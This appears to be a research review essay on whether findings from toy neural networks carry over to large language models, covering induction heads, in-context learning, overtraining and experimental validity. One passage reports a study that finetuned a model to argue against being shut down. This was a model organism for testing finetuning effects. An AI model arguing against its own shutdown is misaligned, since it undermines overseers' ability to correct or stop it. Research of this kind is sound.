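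The gain in reasoning depth did not appear in models trained on real text. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. This takes two steps, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

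Much smaller transformers learned far longer chains on Depo, so the two-step failure probably comes from the training text rather than a limit of the architecture. These runs also can't test the toy models' prediction that transformers learn long chains faster than linear models, because none of the models in the runs learned even two steps reliably.

### Adding skills after pretraining

Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples in pretraining, the long first stage of training, rather than adding them later. In an earlier experiment in the series, ordinary finetuning did not teach a model to correct mistakes after it had been pretrained only on error-free solutions to mathematics problems. To learn this, the model needed about as much further training as it had received in pretraining. Such extended training between pretraining and final finetuning is often called mid-training.

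Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, teaches new ways of reasoning. Allen-Zhu cites work in which it mostly made existing ones more reliable, and other work in which long training added new ones. These effects are hard to tell apart in models trained on web text because nobody knows exactly what the model could do beforehand. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies how the three training stages work together.

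### Closer to natural text

Another approach keeps the language natural but restricts its content, whereas invented biographies and lists of links leave out most of what makes language difficult. *TinyStories* (2023) is a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models trained on it with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with only one transformer layer, wrote several paragraphs of fluent and consistent text with almost perfect grammar. Models with around 125 million parameters trained on broader text rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words.

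This fits Muckatira and colleagues' results with filtered text, but the comparison is biased in favour of the small models. They learned from unusually clean text written by much larger models, and GPT-4 also graded their stories.

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, applied a similar restriction to a much larger network. They filtered a collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of elementary-school material, leaving out concepts, facts and vocabulary taught after Grade 5 (about age 11). They then trained a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on this text. The restricted data makes it a toy model, though it is as large as many models in everyday use.

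The model's language is good enough for open-ended questions, and researchers can compare the limits of its knowledge with a school curriculum. They can therefore check whether a method adds an ability or only brings out one the model already had. The methods they tried helped the model make better use of what it knew, but did not improve its abilities outside the curriculum.

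## Do toy findings hold in large language models?

Canon layers improved models trained on real text, as Allen-Zhu had predicted from toy tasks, but the expected gain in reasoning depth didn't appear. Tests of other toy findings have also had mixed results.

### Is a prompt like a round of finetuning?

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a trained layer of linear attention takes a step of gradient descent, and hypothesized that language models learn from context by a similar mechanism. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) looked for signs of this in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text.

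They took up to eight labelled examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, and used them in two ways. In one condition the examples went into the prompt. In the other, the researchers finetuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent and then tested it without any examples in the prompt. They compared the results using three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of questions for which the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
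- **Token overlap** is the share of the ten most probable tokens that two outputs have in common.
- **Overlap cosine similarity** also compares the probabilities of the shared tokens, with a penalty for tokens that are not shared.

There was a clear gap on all three. In-context learning was usually more accurate than finetuning, and reordering the examples in a prompt changed the outputs much less than finetuning on them instead did. Reordering still had some effect, which is also evidence against equivalence, because ordinary gradient descent averages over the examples and their order cannot matter. LLaMA's in-context learning was also more sensitive to order than SGD and Adam, two common variants of gradient descent.

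Low overlap is not decisive evidence against equivalence. When Shen and colleagues compared finetuned versions of LLaMA that differed only in their training settings, most pairs also had little overlap, so by the same standard two runs of gradient descent would not be equivalent to each other.

The main reply to the study is that it tested a different claim from the toy one. Von Oswald and colleagues' networks were trained only on prompts full of regression examples, so training directly rewarded learning from examples. LLaMA's training text rarely has that form. In the toy construction, gradient descent improves a small linear model that exists only implicitly, in the vectors passing through the network, and leaves the transformer's own weights unchanged. Shen and colleagues make much the same distinction. They accept that suitable weights can simulate gradient descent, but deny that this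 is evidence about the weights that ordinary pretraining produces.

They tried to approximate the implicit model by finetuning only the value matrix of a single layer, and the gap remained. But they were guessing where such a model might be, and searching every part of the network was not feasible. They also point out that, at LLaMA's size, the construction would need over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and far fewer are. This is weak evidence, because the same calculation in rotated coordinates would have few zeros.

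For LLaMA-7B, putting examples in the prompt does not have the same effect as finetuning on them. These tests do not rule out the narrower idea that some attention layers improve an implicit model step by step, but the direct evidence for it still comes from toy networks.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Olsson and colleagues had stronger evidence connecting their small models to large ones, because they found induction heads in both. They claimed that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offers a competing explanation. It identified attention heads whose outputs together represent the task in a prompt. For example, given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", these heads produce a vector that stands for something like "name the capital". Adding that vector to the residual stream can make a model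 name capitals even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by giving every head two scores. The induction score measures how much the head attends to the right token when a sequence of 50 random tokens repeats. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

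The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. Seven of the models had no overlap, and the others had 5–15%. But the scores were correlated, with function-vector heads typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

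Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations again, keeping any head that was also in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference grew with model size.

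The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on answers but selected induction heads by where they attend. However, they used separate tasks to select the heads and to test the ablations, so the result is not circular.

Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much the loss fell between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The results therefore support part of their claim. Induction heads help a model predict text with a long context, but they are not the main source of its ability to learn a task from examples, at least in the larger models in this study.

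Induction heads may still be important earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

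Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism. The heads might also do both jobs and only appear to give up induction because their attention becomes more spread out. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, since function-vector heads with low induction scores were still important in the ablations. A better test would be to stop induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop, much as Singh and colleagues controlled parts of a circuit while training their toy network.

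### Copying common and rare tokens

As diagrammed, an induction circuit works for any tokens A and B. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in models trained on web text. They gave Pythia and Llama models a sequence of random tokens, then some unrelated tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and checked whether the models continued it correctly. In a harder version, they inserted different random tokens into each copy, just before the sequence's last two tokens, so the copies no longer matched exactly.

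| Model | Exact repetition | 5 random tokens inserted | 10 random tokens inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Pythia 160M | 51.8% | 17.9% | 8.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 99.3% | 64.9% | 45.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 99.9% | 84.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 93.7% |

The models cannot have memorized random sequences, so their ability to copy is real, but it was weaker for rare tokens. Counting every token in the training text was impractical, so Niu and colleagues roughly estimated rarity from a token's number in the vocabulary. The software that builds the vocabulary merges common strings first, so higher numbers usually mean rarer tokens. For Pythia 12B, the correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.76. That model also learned to copy common tokens first, between steps 512 and 1,000, and the gap between common and rare tokens narrowed with further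 training but never closed.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm that works the same way for every input. That seems right as a description of the behaviour, but it isn't strong evidence against induction heads. An induction head matches one vector against another, and a model may have less precise vectors for tokens it has rarely seen. The same circuit would then make more mistakes on those tokens.

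Other simple tasks were much harder than copying. When each example showed four random words followed by the second of them, Pythia 12B picked the right word for a new list only 22.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 77.8% when the rule was to pick the first word and 90.1% when it was to pick the last. So near-perfect copying is a poor guide to whether a model can learn a rule from examples, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's results.

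### Building a toy finding into a language model

Another way to test a toy finding is to build it into a language model and see whether the model improves. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with a relative of the induction head. Its toy data came from invented languages, each defined by a random machine with up to 12 main states. In each state, the machine can produce only certain symbols, and each symbol leads to another state. The network saw 10 to 20 strings from a new language and had to predict each next symbol.

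A transformer trained on this task formed what the researchers call n-gram heads. Two early layers each read the previous position, together giving every position a record of the two symbols before it. A later head then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent symbols. For example, if the string ends in "nh", and "nh" was followed earlier by "a" twice and "b" once, the head gives two thirds of its weight to "a" and one third to "b". This extends the statistical induction heads of Edelman and colleagues from matching one token to matching two.

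The transformer's predictions were closer to those of a simple model based on such counts than to the true probabilities. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, they differed by 0.16 from the simple model's predictions and by 0.36 from the true probabilities. The predictions of two transformers that started from different random weights differed by 0.11.

Akyürek and colleagues then wrote heads of this kind by hand, with fixed attention that matches the last one, two or three tokens. They put these heads into language models with 340 million parameters in place of two ordinary layers, which kept the size the same, and trained the models on 7 billion tokens of web text. The table gives the perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. RetNet and GLA are alternatives to the transformer that need less computation for long contexts.

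| Architecture | Ordinary | With n-gram heads | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

Matching longer sequences was important. When all the added heads in GLA matched only one token, as an ordinary induction head does, the improvement was just 0.7%.

This is good evidence that counting short sequences in the context is useful for ordinary text. It doesn't show that language models normally form these heads by themselves. If they all did so easily, building them in should help less. The experiment also used small models and little training text by language-model standards, and a longer run might reduce the advantage. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers have passed a tougher test in this respect.

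### Starting a task and continuing it

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, used a toy task to make a prediction about how abilities develop during training. Their data consisted of series of vectors in which each vector comes from the last by a fixed rotation or reflection,

xᵢ₊₁ = Uxᵢ.

U was a random 5 × 5 matrix that differed between series. Each training sequence switched back and forth between several series, and a label at every switch showed which one came next. The labels changed between sequences, so the network had to learn their meaning from the context.

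When a series resumes, the network can predict its first new vector only by using the label to find where that series stopped. For later vectors, it can also identify the series from the previous vector. A transformer with 2.4 million parameters learned to predict these later vectors long before it learned to predict the first. Its error on the first vector stayed high until about 15 million training examples with one earlier series, or about 25 million with five, and then fell sharply.

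To check whether the network used different methods for the two predictions, Daniels and colleagues gave it the wrong label. Its first prediction went wrong, but the later ones hardly changed. They also arranged the data so that every series passed through the same point on resuming, so the first vector no longer identified the series. The network failed to predict the second vector, although the label still contained the information needed to do so. In a similar network with about 33,000 connections, they found a small circuit for each prediction. One had 200 connections and the other had 40, with none in common.

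They then looked for a similar gap in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). The prompt contained two English-to-Spanish translations, labelled only "X:" and "Y:", and a new English sentence. Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps. Accuracy on the second token was higher before the jump and improved more gradually. The gap disappeared when the labels said "English:" and "Spanish:", so the model had been able to start a translation but had failed to infer the task from the examples.

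The behaviour matches the toy prediction, but the test covered only one task, with 100 prompts per checkpoint. The researchers did not look for separate circuits in OLMo. The second token of a Spanish word can often be predicted from the first, so the model may have produced it from stored knowledge without using the examples.

*Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall*, a workshop paper on the same task, also uses the toy model to test an idea from research on language models, that an ability appears once the training loss falls to a certain level, whatever the model's size. In Daniels and colleagues' experiments with networks of four sizes, the three larger ones began to restart series at nearly the same loss, and the smallest did so at a somewhat higher loss.

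### When longer pretraining makes finetuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that training a model on more text can make it a worse starting point for finetuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. Developers usually expect the opposite. According to *Beyond benchmarks*, a workshop talk about the discovery, the idea came from stylized models and was then tested on real ones.

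Their simplest model is a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Adding random noise to the trained weights stands in for finetuning. If each layer is a d × d matrix and the noise has variance γ², then learning one more feature of strength σ changes the expected loss after the noise by

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 changes the loss by −1.5 × 2 = −3, a large improvement. Learning one of strength 0.2 changes it by 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06, which makes the network slightly worse. Without noise, both features would have helped. With noise, learning the weak feature raises the loss overall because it makes the network more sensitive to changes in its weights, and this effect is larger than the feature's benefit.

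Springer and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Longer pretraining made the models more easily damaged by a given amount of noise and by finetuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Choosing the best learning rate for each finetuning task removed the problem in some cases but not others.

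In a larger test, the researchers finetuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before finetuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After finetuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks, matching a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers did not see this reversal in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

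The toy model thus pointed to a real effect, but its explanation may be incomplete. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate changed over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to lowering the learning rate during pretraining. They find that this increases the model's sharpness, meaning that its loss rises more steeply when the weights change, and that finetuning then causes more forgetting. Springer and colleagues' linear theory does not include this change in learning rate, so it cannot explain that part of the effect.

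### Simplified language and larger models

Muckatira and colleagues instead looked for the abilities of large models in small ones. A 165-million-parameter model slightly beat Pythia 1B on average across eight tests, but this result depends heavily on one of them, RTE, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. The small model scored 0.79 on RTE and Pythia 1B scored 0.50. On the other seven tests, Pythia's average was slightly higher, 0.63 compared with 0.62.

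The filtered version of RTE may also have had only 14 questions, since the scores of all eight models in the comparison fit a test of that size (11 right answers give 0.79, and 7 give 0.50). Pythia 1B clearly outperformed the small model on grammar questions (0.83 versus 0.76) and elementary science questions (0.56 versus 0.42).

There is stronger evidence that this kind of toy model reproduces a general pattern of language-model training. The loss of models trained on the simplified text fell roughly as a power of their size, the amount of data and the computing power used, as it does for large models trained on ordinary text. But the evidence that simple text lets a small model match a much larger one is weaker than it appears from the averages.

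### Lessons about finetuning

In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy tested whether lessons about finetuning carry over between toy models, model organisms and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Their experiments with boxed answers tested a lesson from alignment training in a toy model. Another lesson, that a model can lose abilities when it trains on text written by a different model, came from model organisms. They tested it in toy models and then in alignment training.

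For the toy version, they finetuned a 4-billion-parameter model to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. Two sets of training answers started from the same text, but GPT-4.1 rewrote one set and the model itself rewrote the other. The model kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, when it trained on its own rewrites, but training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the intended behaviour more strongly.

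They then examined a 32-billion-parameter model that an existing alignment project had trained on answers written by Claude. Its GPQA accuracy had fallen, as expected from the lesson. Mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated questions recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the intended behaviour. Answers that another Claude model wrote to the same questions did not restore the accuracy, so the benefit depended on which model wrote the answers and not just on the extra variety.

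Adding the model's own answers only after the alignment training restored its accuracy, but the intended behaviour faded. The behaviour also faded in a separate test of further harmless training. At the worst point, a model that had received only alignment finetuning lost 88% of the change in behaviour, while one that had also gone through midtraining lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

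The toy models in this transfer were more similar to the large model than those in the others. They were pretrained language models from the same Qwen family, and only the behaviour studied was simple. De la Fuente and Conmy say that perhaps none of the results are especially surprising.

### What the successes share

In the successful cases, researchers could state the toy result as a prediction about a measurable property of a language model: its perplexity with n-gram heads, its accuracy on the first and second tokens of a translation, or its scores after finetuning. In the disputed cases, key terms changed meaning between the toy models and the large ones. "Gradient descent" first meant improving an implicit linear model, then finetuning LLaMA's own weights. "In-context learning" first meant a fall in loss over a long text, then solving a task from ten examples.

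The toy settings whose findings transferred well also kept a feature of real training that matters for the effect. For example, ordinary text repeats short sequences, and its first words often reveal what kind of text will follow. Developers also change a model's weights after pretraining. A network trained only on lists of regression examples has less in common with a language model.

The toy results that carried over to large language models were mostly predictions or useful designs, not complete mechanisms. No test used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, and most went no higher than 12 billion. The role of induction heads changed between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, so a result that holds at the tested sizes could still change in the largest models.

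## How can a toy result mislead, and what guards against it?

Some toy findings fail in large language models because the two settings differ. Others were never sound, because of an unlucky random seed, say, or a badly chosen learning rate. König and colleagues sort such failures into four kinds, using a scheme from the social sciences. They treat research on large models as an attempt to measure what a change in training does, such as the effect of extra mathematical text on a test score. If ψ is the full training recipe, a the change and y the outcome, the effect is

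τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where ∅ means no change and E is the average over repeated runs. Repeating the largest runs would cost too much, so researchers measure something cheaper. Each kind of validity is a condition that the cheaper measurement has to meet:

| Validity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Statistical | The estimate is reliable, given the number of runs |
| Internal | The change caused the difference |
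| External | The change would have the same effect under the target recipe |
| Construct | The change and the outcome are the ones in the research question |

König and colleagues were writing about proxy models and other substitutes that use less compute than real training runs, not about toy models. A toy model usually replaces the data as well as reducing the compute, which threatens construct validity as well as external validity. For example, "more tasks" means more coefficient vectors in a regression experiment, but its meaning in web text is much vaguer. External validity is also harder to check, because a proxy can be scaled up in steps to the target model, while a network trained on regression problems doesn't become a language model as it grows.

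### Statistical validity: seeds and tuning

Networks trained with different random seeds can learn different things, even if everything else is the same. In Gibson and colleagues' 64 runs with 94 Markov chains, the induction head either formed early or did not form at all. If two such outcomes are equally likely, three runs will agree by chance a quarter of the time, and a researcher who stops there will report that outcome as what the network does. If half the runs reach 100% accuracy and the rest 0%, reporting only the 50% average hides the split.

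The safeguard is to train with many seeds and report every run. Even then, if an outcome never appears in 20 runs, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs in less than about 14% of runs.

A less obvious source of error is tuning, the search for good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning matters in small language models. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, a range where earlier work had found such laws unreliable, and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million.

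With 4 configurations of hyperparameters at each size, there was no visible scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices, such as how to count parameters, made much less difference.

Small models need this wide search because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying one random configuration of the larger model is about as likely to find a good one as trying four of the smaller model.

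Comparisons between small models can therefore favour one of two equally good designs by chance. Suppose a researcher tries four random configurations of each design at 4 million parameters. Each design has a 28% chance (1 − 0.921⁴) of getting at least one good configuration. In about 40% of such comparisons, only one design will get one, and it will probably look better. With 64 configurations each, this happens about 1% of the time. These percentages come from language models and may not apply to a toy task, but a toy study that compares two architectures at one learning rate has the same problem. Both designs need an equally thorough search, and the report should state the size of that search.

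Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of whether a transformer should normalize its vectors before each component (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Researchers had taken almost three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues reached the same conclusion using small models of three sizes, with 128 to 512 configurations at each size. Pre-norm scaled better over the tested range, and post-norm was harder to tune at every size.

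Extrapolating further was less successful because the prediction depended on an assumption about the minimum possible loss. The curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own minimum, but that pre-norm would keep its advantage if they shared one. Small differences in the fit grow far from the data, so the comparison is most reliable near the sizes tested.

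Their method also requires the training data to stay the same. Models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they learned from the same data, so a lower loss on a new dataset may not mean better abilities. Toy studies that vary the data therefore can't use loss as a proxy for ability.

### Internal validity: what caused the result

Internal validity is usually the strong point of a toy experiment, since the researcher sets everything about the data and training. But changing one property can also change another. If the total number of training sequences is fixed at about a million, raising the number of tasks from 1,024 to 32,768 cuts the number of sequences per task from 1,024 to 32. What looks like an effect of task diversity could then be an effect of repetition, which is why Raventós and colleagues also varied the length of training.

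Poor tuning can also damage internal validity. If a researcher uses one learning rate for every network and it happens to suit one design, that design will perform best with every seed, and repeating the experiment will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

A claim that a circuit produces an answer needs another kind of control, because it is about the finished network, whereas the formula for τ compares two ways of training one. A circuit may appear together with an ability without causing it, and a probe may read a quantity from the network's vectors that the network doesn't use. A better test is to change the suspected component and predict what will happen, as in the reanalysis of the taxi-route model, where editing the represented position changed the next turn. The same edit to a random component serves as a control, because almost any large disturbance can make a network worse.

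Comparing outputs can also rule out a candidate method before anyone examines the network's internals. This is possible when two candidates make different predictions on some sequences, as Gibson and colleagues' Bayes predictors do. The comparison can't show how the network carries out the method that remains.

### External validity: from the toy to the real system

An effect measured under a small recipe ψ′ is externally valid if

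τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ).

Small runs alone cannot establish this, because the right-hand side refers to the large model. This is already a problem for proxies. König and colleagues note that small runs often predict the loss of larger ones well, but several scaling laws hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. In one case they cite, conclusions from proxies about which data to use no longer held when other training settings changed. A toy model differs from its target in size, data and settings all at once, so it is not surprising that the claims about gradient descent and induction heads did not carry over intact.

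Liu recommends interpolation, which means building a series of models between the toy and the real system and changing one feature at a time. If the toy and the real system behave differently, the first place to look for the reason is the feature that changed when the behaviour did.

In one of Liu's examples, a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, showed an interesting behaviour when trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the behaviour with two-dimensional points and a small MLP. But a measure that worked in this toy version did not work in the original, and it was unclear whether the two had the same mechanism. Liu suggested starting from the original instead, keeping the full-size network and reducing the data to ten images, one per class. In another project, the student's simple dataset failed to reproduce the behaviour of the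 real one. The team then realized that the real data had an adjustable parameter they could use to simplify it.

In a small interpolation within the grokking experiments, Truong added LayerNorm to a transformer and changed nothing else. This showed that LayerNorm affects how far the network has settled by the time it generalizes. Without that test, it would have been hard to tell which of the many differences between MLPs and transformers mattered.

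Changing one feature at a time can give the wrong answer when two features work together. Suppose a behaviour needs both natural text and twelve layers, and the toy has neither. A researcher who adds them one after the other will see the behaviour only after the second change, and will attribute it to that change alone. Testing all four combinations of two features is easy, but ten features have 1,024 combinations. A more practical check is to start from the real system as well and remove each feature separately. In this example, removing either one would destroy the behaviour, which shows that both are necessary.

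### Behaviours that seem to need scale

Interpolation needs a toy version to start from, but some abilities may exist only in large models. König and colleagues accept this objection for proxy models. If an ability appears only above some size, no proxy below that size can show it. Performance on particular tasks often doesn't improve smoothly, even though loss usually does. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

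The objection is weaker against toy models because the size at which an ability appears depends on the data. For example, Garg and colleagues' network needed only 9.5 million parameters to learn new linear functions from its prompt.

A toy result can mislead because the small network may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism, or the behaviour may only look the same. Small networks also can't be used to study abilities that nobody has reproduced at small scale. For those, the better option is to keep a large network and simplify its data, as *LittleLearner* did with elementary-school text. In either case, a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If a small network learns something, large size was not essential. If it fails, the cause could be its size, its data or its training, and a larger model may well succeed.

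### Construct validity: measuring the right thing

Construct validity fails when an experiment measures something other than what the researcher set out to measure. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. To find out how much private text a model would reveal after pretraining, researchers often finetune an already trained model on that text. Finetuning usually repeats each example several times, whereas in pretraining the model may see it only once, early on, and then tends to forget it. The experiment therefore measures a real causal effect of finetuning but overestimates the privacy risk from pretraining.

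Toy-model results often mislead when a finding about an artificial task is given a broad name such as "reasoning". In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-letter strings and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction to apply F1 and then F2, the network had to write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. Each dataset covered all 456,976 possible strings, and the default network had four layers and about 68,000 parameters.

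The network was perfect on pairs of operations it had trained on. On other pairs it did badly, though in two quite different ways:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Written steps right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% | 100% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the answers were right because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. When asked to apply F2 and then F1, the network wrote the step for the opposite order and still arrived at CCYN. When Zhao and colleagues combined F2 with a third operation, reversal, the order did matter, and the network got no answers right on the swapped pair.

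A network trained only on two-step problems also failed on problems with one or three steps, and one trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters. Finetuning on about 0.015% of the new data quickly repaired the failures on new pairs. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage", a form of pattern matching that fails outside the training distribution. They concluded that this also applies to large pretrained models.

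In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the task involves computation, not reasoning. It has only one procedure to follow, so it never requires choosing between approaches, noticing a mistake or going back. Large reasoning models do these things constantly, in ordinary language, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried". Goedecke also argues that the network was too small for its results to show much about reasoning, and that people reason badly outside their own fields too, so failure on unfamiliar problems doesn't show that a model's reasoning is fake.

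The first objection is the most serious because it concerns what the experiment measured. One can accept it without agreeing that all reasoning needs language. The point about people is an argument against the word "mirage" but not against the measurements.

Zhao and colleagues have partly answered the objection about size. They found the same pattern in networks of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and they also finetuned two pretrained language models on the letter task. On an unseen pair, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% of the full chains right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. But finetuning lasted 24,000 steps with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of a very narrow task. The result shows what such training does to a large model, but not how the model reasons about the varied problems it normally sees.

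Toy experiments can also have design flaws unrelated to size or language. In one test, a network trained only on F2 had to apply F1. Its accuracy was 0%, but "F1" is an arbitrary symbol whose meaning wasn't given in the training data, so no learner could have known what to do. Researchers can avoid this mistake by first working out how well the best possible predictor would do with the same training data. If that predictor also fails, the test can't reveal a weakness in the network.

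The test with three training pairs is fairer, since the network had seen both operations in both positions, but three pairs are very few. Whenever the first instruction in the training data was F1, the second was F2, so a network could ignore the second instruction in those cases and still make no mistakes. Training therefore didn't require it to learn the operations as separate, reusable steps.

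Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had used a similar task with far more variety and got nearly the opposite result. Their networks applied up to five functions in a row to a string of six symbols. Each of the five positions offered four functions or no change, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. In this toy setting, a transformer trained on between about 30 and 100 combinations with the intermediate strings written out was almost perfect on all 3,125. Without the written strings, it failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000.

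The training data also needed the right kind of variety. Networks trained only on single functions did not learn to combine them, and networks trained on the functions only in a standard order could not handle other orders. The number of combinations probably explains the two studies' different results, but this is unproven because the studies also differ in other ways. A test could add operations to the letter task a few at a time and look for the point where the network begins to solve unseen pairs.

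Later work fits this reading. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that the error on a chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps. The constant doesn't depend on the chain's length, though the sum can still grow with length. The result requires each step to resemble steps in the training data. In their experiments, models trained with written steps solved longer and unseen combinations if each step explicitly stated the current situation.

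The results of reinforcement learning also depend heavily on the training data. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model pretrained only on two separate operations scored 0% on their combination, and reinforcement learning helped only when pretraining had included a modest share of combined examples. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports much better results on unseen combinations of string operations when reinforcement learning followed finetuning. But recombining steps is easier than coming up with new ones, and in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on basic skills transferred poorly to tasks that also needed an operation the model had not practised.

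The letter experiment does support the narrower claim that a network trained on a handful of fixed procedures can memorize them without learning their parts, and that its written steps and its answer can then disagree. This is a useful warning about narrow finetuning and about treating a neat chain of steps as proof that the answer follows from it, but it is not evidence that reasoning in large models is an illusion. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Zhao and colleagues more cautiously ask when and why chain-of-thought reasoning succeeds or fails, a question that suits their experiment better than the one in the title.

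### A study from start to finish

A hypothetical example shows how the safeguards work together. Suppose a language model sometimes keeps using an old value after its prompt has corrected it. The text gives a door code as 4, repeats it, and later gives it as 7, but the model still answers 4. Perhaps the model treats the single 7 as an error, and would answer 7 if other corrections in the same text had stayed in place. This behaviour is narrow enough to measure in both a toy network and a language model.

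The smallest task that shows it might be a list of names, each followed by a digit. The list ends with a name, and the network has to give that name's true digit. The digits are redrawn for every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help. In half the sequences, every mention is accurate, but a name's digit has a 20% chance of changing between mentions. In the other half, the digits never change, but each mention has a 20% chance of being wrong. A changed or wrong digit is equally likely to be any of the other nine.

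The next step is to compute the best possible predictions before training anything. If a name has appeared with 4, 4 and 7, and there is no other evidence, Bayes' rule gives:

| Assumption | Probability of 4 | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits change | 0% | 100% |
| Mentions can be wrong | 97% | 3% |
| Either kind, equally common | 44% | 56% |

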